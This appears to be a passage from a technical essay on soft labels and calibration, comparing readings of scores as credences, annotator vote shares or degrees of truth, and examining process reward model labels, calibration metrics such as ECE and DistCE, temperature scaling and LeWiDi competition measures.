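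Girrbach and colleagues also asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. These scores generally ranked pairs of responses at least as well as ordinary ratings did, but they matched human and GPT-4 ratings less closely because most were near 0 or 1. A judge can be almost certain that a response is good enough for a "yes" without rating it near the top of the scale.

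### The share of continuations that succeed

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. To produce its training labels automatically, developers have a language model continue from a step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step. Their soft label is the share that succeed, and their hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

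The share estimates the chance that this model will reach the right answer from this step. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, that differs from whether the step is correct. A correct first step in a hard problem may lead to success in three of eight attempts and get 0.375, while a wrong step in an easy problem may get 0.875 because the model usually corrects the mistake later. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with scores above zero are wrong. It therefore divides the share after a step by the share before it to measure whether the step helped. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that judge a step's correctness and for models that predict eventual success.

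Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that soft and hard labels worked about equally well on their full set of 3 million examples. They then kept only the 1.5 million examples where an AI judge's location for the first error matched the one inferred from the continuations. On this smaller set, models trained on hard labels did clearly better, both at finding the first wrong step and at choosing the best of eight solutions.

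The first test is whether each step is correct, and a step is either correct or not. A soft label of 0.375 for a correct step is therefore wrong as a label for correctness, even if it is exactly the chance of success. The filtering also favored hard labels, because it kept the examples where the hard labels and the judge located the error in the same place. The experiment is good evidence against using chances of success as labels for correctness, but it doesn't show that the soft labels are poor estimates of the chance of success.

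An estimated chance can itself be uncertain. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on the shares directly and calls those near 0.5 uncertain, but a million continuations could establish that the chance is very close to 0.5. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep the two apart by having the model predict a chance μ and a number κ that expresses how reliable the prediction is. The standard deviation of the predicted chance is

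$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For μ = 0.7, this is 0.10 if κ is 20 and 0.26 if κ is 2. The researchers trained the model on the number of successes in 16 continuations and used it to choose among 16 solutions, penalizing steps with unreliable scores. Across four versions of the model, final accuracy was on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a model trained only on the shares.

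How to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. If three steps have independent chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is their product, 0.315. If the same numbers are chances of eventually reaching the right answer, the solution's chance after the third step is 0.9, because that estimate already reflects the earlier steps. In practice, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that choosing solutions by the last step's score worked best for models trained on continuations, while the product or the lowest score worked better for models trained on human or AI judgements of correctness.

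## What calibration means under each reading

With T for the quantity that a model's scores stand for, calibration requires that

$$E[T\mid \text{score}=q]=q$$

for every score q that the model gives. Each reading of a soft label supplies a different T. For a credence, T is the correct answer, 1 or 0. For an annotator share, T is the vote of an annotator picked at random, which is also 1 or 0. For a degree of truth, T is the degree itself, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

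Suppose a company has a panel that rules on whether replies break its rudeness policy. Many readers have also said whether they find each reply rude. Assume for now that somebody knows each reply's degree of rudeness.

| Reply | Panel's ruling | Voted label | Share of readers who say "rude" | Degree of rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
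| D | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A model that gives all five replies a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of what a random reader will say. The same score is 0.1 too high as a credence about the panel's rulings, 0.1 too low as a credence about the voted label, and 0.2 too high as an estimate of the degree of rudeness. Lowering every score to 0.6 would calibrate the model to the rulings, but no longer to the readers.

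### Observing the target

To test whether credences are calibrated, a researcher needs the correct answers from a source other than the votes, such as a dictionary or the panel. One answer per item is enough, because calibration concerns averages over many items.

One vote per item is also enough to test whether a model's scores match the share of annotators who would say "yes". If a model scores 1,000 replies at 0.7, a researcher can show each reply to one randomly chosen reader. About 700 of the votes should be "yes" if the model is calibrated, with a standard deviation of about 14. Degrees of truth are harder to test, because no reference source lists them and a single yes-or-no vote doesn't measure a degree.

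The target has to be the votes themselves, because anything computed from them may have a different average. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) describes the "correct" label as one sample from the crowd, but in its hate-speech data that label is the majority vote of a few people. If 70% of people would say "yes", a random vote is "yes" 70% of the time, but the majority of three random votes is "yes" 78% of the time. The paper's soft labels for these data also differ from the vote shares, because they come from an exponential formula that turns a vote of three to two into 0.73. A model that matched this label would overstate the actual share, which is 0.6.

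Soft labels can accurately record disagreement among annotators and still be poorly calibrated as credences. In one dataset of 800 text pairs, the vote shares record exactly how ten people voted on each pair. When Singer and colleagues treated these shares as credences and tested them against reference labels, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.9 percentage points.

A model can pass the test without knowing how people divide on any particular item. If everyone calls 700 of the 1,000 replies rude and nobody calls the other 300 rude, a model that scores every reply 0.7 still passes. Collecting a second vote on each reply would reveal this. Two readers of the same reply would never disagree, whereas they would disagree 42% of the time if every reply split people 70 to 30.

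### The perfect predictor that fails the test

Studies of calibration commonly treat the label with the most votes as the correct answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that this penalizes even an "oracle" that outputs the exact share of annotators who chose each label. The oracle's top answer is always the label with the most votes, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is that label's share of the votes, which is below 100% wherever annotators disagreed. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts the gap between accuracy and confidence as an error.

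They measured this error on about 1,500 pairs from ChaosNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. At most three of the five original annotators had agreed on each of these pairs. The oracle's ECE was 0.25. Since its accuracy is 1, this means that the top label received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model that they had fine-tuned in the usual way, had an ECE of 0.14, although it chose the most popular label for only 74% of the pairs.

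The result shows that a model usually can't be calibrated both to voted labels and to random votes when people disagree, but it doesn't show that calibration to voted labels is meaningless. Whether most annotators would choose "entailment" has a definite answer, and somebody who has seen all 100 votes should have a credence close to 1 in that answer, not 0.75. Baan and colleagues assume that a perfect predictor of the vote shares should count as perfectly calibrated, which is right if the developer wants the score to be a share.

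In place of ECE, they require the model's probability for each label to equal the share of people who would choose it, on every single item. This is stricter than the condition on averages, and the model that gives 0.7 to all 1,000 replies would fail it. They propose three measures of how far a model falls short:

- *Entropy calibration error* (EntCE) is the entropy of the model's output minus the entropy of the votes. It is positive if the model spreads its probability more widely than people spread their votes.
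- *Ranking calibration score* (RankCS) is the fraction of items on which the model puts the labels in the same order as the votes do.
- *Distribution calibration error* (DistCE) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the shares. With two labels, it is simply the distance between the model's score and the share.

DistCE catches mistakes that the entropy error and the ranking score miss. If 70% of people say "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the entropy error is zero even though the model favors the minority answer. The ranking score ignores the size of the probabilities, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 count the same as 0.99 and 0.01.

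The researchers then applied temperature scaling. It lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, which would normally count as a great success. But the average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, even though they chose the best temperature using the test items. Flattening the outputs removed some very large errors, but it also reduced the number of items on which the model matched the votes almost exactly.

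To see what a good result would look like, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and measured how far their distribution was from that of all 100. The errors were much smaller than RoBERTa's. This slightly understates the error of a 20-vote sample, because the 20 votes are part of the 100. Twenty new votes would have typical errors about 22% larger, but still smaller than RoBERTa's.

### Correcting a model towards the wrong target

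Tao and colleagues calculate ECE using a label drawn at random for each item, in proportion to the annotators' votes, and average the result over 100 draws. The drawn label is the random vote in the condition for annotator shares. Tao and colleagues call it the "true label", which is misleading because it may be one person's minority opinion.

A made-up dataset shows how a correction can help with one target and hurt with the other. The points form three clusters, and all annotators agree about the outer two. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% another, so the voted label there is always the first class. Tao and colleagues trained a small network on the voted labels and applied three standard corrections, also fitted to voted labels.

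| Correction | ECE against voted labels | ECE against random votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Temperature scaling set the temperature to 0.62, which sharpens the outputs. This improved calibration against the voted labels, because the network had been underconfident about them. But it also pushed confidence towards 1 in the middle cluster, where a random annotator agrees with the voted label only 70% of the time. If the clusters are equally large, a model that always gives the voted label a probability of 1 has an error of 0.3/3, or 10%, against random votes. All three corrections brought the network's error close to 10%.

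Tao and colleagues prove that if a model's confidence in the voted label is higher than the label's share on contested items, fitting to voted labels produces a lower temperature than fitting to shares. For one network on the CIFAR-10H photographs, the temperature was 2.03 when fitted to voted labels and 3.18 when fitted to shares, so the usual correction, which uses voted labels, flattened the outputs too little.

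Another of their propositions is that the error against the shares grows as annotators become more divided, provided that the model's confidence does not depend on how divided they are. This is correct if the confidence is also close to 1, as the proof assumes, but not for every constant confidence. If the confidence is always 0.9, for example, the error is 0.1 on unanimous items, falls to zero where the top label has 90% of the votes, and rises only after that. In the three combinations of model and dataset that the researchers plotted, the error rose steadily with disagreement.

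They then refitted the corrections on four datasets. The table shows one model's ECE against random votes on each dataset. The second column comes from fitting the temperature to the full distribution of votes, and the third from fitting it to a single random vote per item. For the last column, the researchers had only the voted label, and they softened it by an amount based on the model's average uncertainty.

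| Dataset | Voted labels | All votes | One vote per item | Softened voted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.45% | 1.57% |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.82% | 4.16% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 18.72% | 9.76% | 10.09% | 9.34% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 22.25% | 5.13% | 5.07% | 5.05% |

The choice of target mattered more than the flexibility of the method. A more flexible correction, fitted to all the votes, reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, but when fitted to voted labels, it did worse than temperature scaling in seven of eight comparisons.

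One vote per item works as well as the full distribution because a randomly chosen vote has the same effect on average, and the random differences between votes largely cancel out over thousands of items. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore correct a model's calibration by asking one randomly chosen person about each item.

The last column shows that ECE can fall without any new information about which items divide people. Softening every voted label by the same amount adds no such information, yet it lowered the error on ChaosNLI from 10.55% to 4.16%. Most of that error came from general overconfidence that one adjustment could remove. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people find cyberbullying, reports a similar result. Adjusting a finished model's outputs with a 12-parameter formula brought its distance from the annotators' distribution to 0.233, and also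 training the model on the distributions lowered this only to 0.228.

The two medical datasets need separate treatment because no dermatologists voted on their images. The researchers generated the votes from tables of how often specialists confuse one condition with another. The ISIC 2019 table gives melanoma 73% of the votes on any image whose reference class is melanoma. A model calibrated to these votes should therefore give melanoma 0.73 on such an image, even if it can recognize the melanoma with certainty. Tao and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that dermatologists can legitimately disagree about a lesion. But the patient wants to know whether the lesion is cancer, which a biopsy can usually settle, so the useful number is a credence.

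### Is a share a probability of being correct?

Wagner and Abend make this objection in general terms, arguing that Baan and colleagues' 2022 paper confuses the proportion of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. Their example is a survey of American adults in which about 10% said the Earth is flat. A model that gives this claim a probability of 0.1 matches the population, but no one with access to the scientific evidence should have a credence of 0.1 in it. The share can also be too low. When a clear majority of reliable, independent judges choose an answer, credence in that answer should be higher than the share who chose it.

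Wagner and Abend also object to chatbots that choose their answers in proportion to public opinion. Such a chatbot would assert that the Earth is flat in one conversation in ten, and in the other nine it would not mention that anyone disagrees. They would prefer a single answer that describes how opinion is divided. Their objection holds even when every opinion is legitimate, because a user who sees one sampled opinion learns nothing about the others.

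The 2022 paper prompts the objection by introducing calibration as a way to find out whether a model's probabilities indicate how likely it is to be correct, and then replacing correctness with the share of annotators who chose each label. But its condition for calibration refers only to how people label an item, so someone can accept it as a test of predicted shares without believing that the majority is probably right.

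*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways researchers use a model's output distribution, as the model's confidence and as a prediction of how people's labels vary. If a model gives every label the same probability, a user can't tell whether all the answers are plausible or the model's answer is unreliable. The usual definition of calibration applies to both uses. An event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time, but the "event" can be either that the model's answer is correct or that an annotator chooses a certain label.

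They propose letting the output distribution represent the variation between people and measuring confidence another way, such as with a second model that predicts the first one's mistakes. They also point out that the annotation instructions matter, because some prescribe one consistent standard and others invite annotators to give their own views. With a prescribed standard, each item has one right label, and a developer can reasonably train the output to be a credence.

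This is a good reply to the flat-Earth example. The shape of the Earth does not depend on opinion, so the share of believers is the wrong target for a credence about it. But if seven in ten readers find a joke offensive and there is no further fact for them to discover, 0.7 can't be a poor estimate of one. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the 2024 paper distinguishes the two quantities, but object that it still looks for them in the model's output probabilities. That is a problem for chatbots, but less so for a classifier trained on annotator shares.

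One number is not enough to separate the quantities. A model may output 0.7 for a joke because it predicts that people will disagree about whether the joke is offensive, or because it can't distinguish a joke that everybody finds offensive from one that nobody does. For such cases, Khurana and colleagues estimate the crowd's distribution separately and let the classifier answer only if its own output is close to that estimate. On sentence inference, this method was better at deciding when to answer than the alternatives they tested, and on hate speech it was about as good. The two distributions can be close even when people are evenly split, so some versions of the method also withhold answers when the classifier's output is spread out.

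### Distances that reward the wrong share

A researcher who wants to check predicted shares item by item has to compare them with a limited number of votes. The choice of distance then affects which prediction gets the best score. Suppose that 60% of a population would call a reply ironic, and that the researcher asks three people. The possible results have these probabilities:

| Observed share | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
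|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.064 | 0.288 | 0.432 | 0.216 |

A model that predicts the true share, 0.6, has an expected absolute distance of 0.230 from the observed share, while one that predicts 2/3 has an expected distance of 0.211. Expected absolute distance is smallest at the median of the possible results, which here is 2/3. If the researcher asks only one person, the best prediction by this measure is 1.

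Squared error does not have this fault, because its best prediction is the mean of the possible results. If s is the true share, n the number of annotators and ŝ the share observed among them, the expected squared error of a prediction p is

$$E\left[(p-\hat s)^2\right]=(p-s)^2+\frac{s(1-s)}{n}.$$

The table compares the best predictions for a true share of 0.6.

| Annotators | Best prediction under absolute distance | Best prediction under squared error |
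|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Baan and colleagues say that one advantage of DistCE is that it is a proper scoring rule. This is wrong when the forecaster is scored against a sample of votes. With one vote per item, a forecaster gets the best expected score by putting all the probability on the most popular label. If the researcher could observe the whole population, DistCE would be zero only at the true shares, which may be what they had in mind. The error hardly affects their own results, because with 100 votes and two labels the best prediction is always within 0.01 of the true share. It matters when other researchers apply DistCE to datasets with three or five votes per item.

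The LeWiDi competition on learning with disagreement is such a case. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced the earlier editions' cross-entropy with distances because cross-entropy had been found to behave counterintuitively. For irony detection, the organizers chose the Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute differences across all labels. With two labels, it is twice the distance in the example.

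Irony items usually receive five votes. If 70% of people would call a reply ironic, the best prediction against five random votes is 0.8. If fewer than about 13% would, the best prediction is 0. A system can therefore improve its score by predicting that nobody will hold a view that one person in ten holds.

If the true share is 0.7, predicting 0.8 rather than 0.7 lowers the expected Manhattan distance by 0.011. This is a small gain, but the two systems that tied for first place on irony were only 0.006 apart. The team behind one of them, PromotionGo, trained its system with absolute error as the loss to match the competition's measure. This loss teaches a model to predict the median of the observed shares. The team also used extra data and combined several models, so the result does not show how much the loss contributed.

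For ratings of sarcasm and paraphrase, LeWiDi uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move along the scale, and how far, to turn the prediction into the observed distribution. This distance equals the sum of the absolute gaps between cumulative shares, such as the share of people who chose 3 or less. Each gap has the same fault. If 60% of people would rate a response 3 or less and four people rate it, the prediction with the smallest expected gap for that share is 0.5 rather than 0.6.

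The squared version of the measure is already in use. Kohli reports it for ChaosNLI, and *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports it alongside the Manhattan distance. Like the distances, it is zero for an exact match with the observed shares. Researchers with at least two votes per item can also correct it for the small number of votes by subtracting

$$\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n-1}.$$

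For three "yes" votes out of five, this is 0.06. On average, the result equals the squared distance between the prediction and the true share, so datasets with different numbers of annotators can be compared more fairly.

### What would be an error about a degree of truth?

The five replies at the start had known degrees of rudeness, but nobody has explained how to determine them. For some words, a developer can set a rule for doing so. Suppose a model estimates from photographs the degree to which people count as "tall". Someone then measures each person and reads the correct degree from an agreed curve. On the earlier curve, centered on 180 cm, a person of 182.6 cm is tall to degree 0.7. Anyone who measures the person can use the curve to show whether the model's estimate is wrong.

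This tests the model's estimates of height and assumes the curve is right. If another developer centers the curve on 178 cm, the same person is tall to degree 0.82, and a model calibrated on the first curve is no longer calibrated. The only evidence for which curve is right is how English speakers use "tall", so measuring more people wouldn't help.

One could therefore let competent speakers decide, meaning people who know the language and all the relevant facts about the case. If they answer "yes" or "no", and the degree of truth is the share who say "yes", T is the same as for an annotator share. As long as the annotators are well informed, the calibration test is also the same, so any model would pass both or fail both.

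If the speakers instead give a number from 0 to 1, T can be their average rating. If readers who rate a curt reply at 0.7 would all vote "yes", a model that outputs 0.7 matches the average rating but not the share of "yes" votes, which is 1. In the sarcasm dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues used, between four and six observers rated each response from 1 to 6, so a researcher could rescale their average to between 0 and 1 and test a model against it. The competition instead used the share of observers who chose each rating. The writers also rated their own responses. A researcher who wants to know how sarcastic a writer meant to be could use that rating as the target, and the observers could all be wrong about it.

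An average rating is still a fact about a group of people. A degree theorist may say that it is only evidence of the degree of truth, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. That comparison works only if ratings can be wrong, and some demonstrably are. If readers rate a reply's rudeness at 0.7 after reading polite replies and at 0.5 after reading abusive ones, at least one average is wrong, assuming the reply's rudeness doesn't depend on what they read before it. Ratings of 0.7 for "rude" and 0.5 for "not rude" can't both be right either, if negation turns x into 1 − x.

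These checks reveal inconsistency but don't show which rating is correct. Suppose the researcher removes the inconsistencies, and well-informed speakers settle on 0.7 whatever the order or wording. It is hard to think of an observation that would then show the true degree to be 0.6. We can check a thermometer, by contrast, against other effects of heat, such as melting ice. The claim that the reply is rude to degree 0.7 is therefore subject to the same tests, with the same results, as the claim that competent speakers would rate it 0.7.

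This need not trouble degree theorists. If speakers' use of a word fixes its meaning, they can't all be wrong about "rude" the way they can all be wrong about an unfamiliar slang word. The two claims can still differ in meaning, since one is about the reply and the other is about its readers. But a developer who reports that a model is calibrated to degrees of truth has compared it with people's ratings, and needs to say who gave them.

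Another difficulty is that calibration to degrees of truth depends on the scale. Suppose a model scores two replies at 0.7 each, and their degrees of rudeness are 0.5 and 0.9. The degrees average 0.7, so the model is calibrated. Squaring every number keeps the replies in the same order, but the degrees become 0.25 and 0.81, which average 0.53, while the model's score becomes 0.49. The model is no longer calibrated. If degrees of truth only represent an order, as some of their defenders say, the choice between these scales is arbitrary.

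Informed speakers may also differ without any of them being wrong, as Keefe's example of the borderline tall man suggests. If a reply has a range of acceptable degrees, as Smith's view allows, a researcher could require only that the model's score fall between the average lower and upper limits. If every value from 0.6 to 0.8 is acceptable for a group of replies, scores of 0.65 and 0.75 are both acceptable, and 0.9 is an error. Speakers would again have to determine the limits, but not agree on a single number.

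Clear cases and comparisons are the tests that require the least agreement about the scale. A model is wrong on any scale if it gives an obviously courteous reply a rudeness score of 0.7, or if it scores a curt reply above an abusive one. But a model that passes both tests can still pass them after all its scores are squared, so passing does not establish that 0.7 is the right score for the curt reply.
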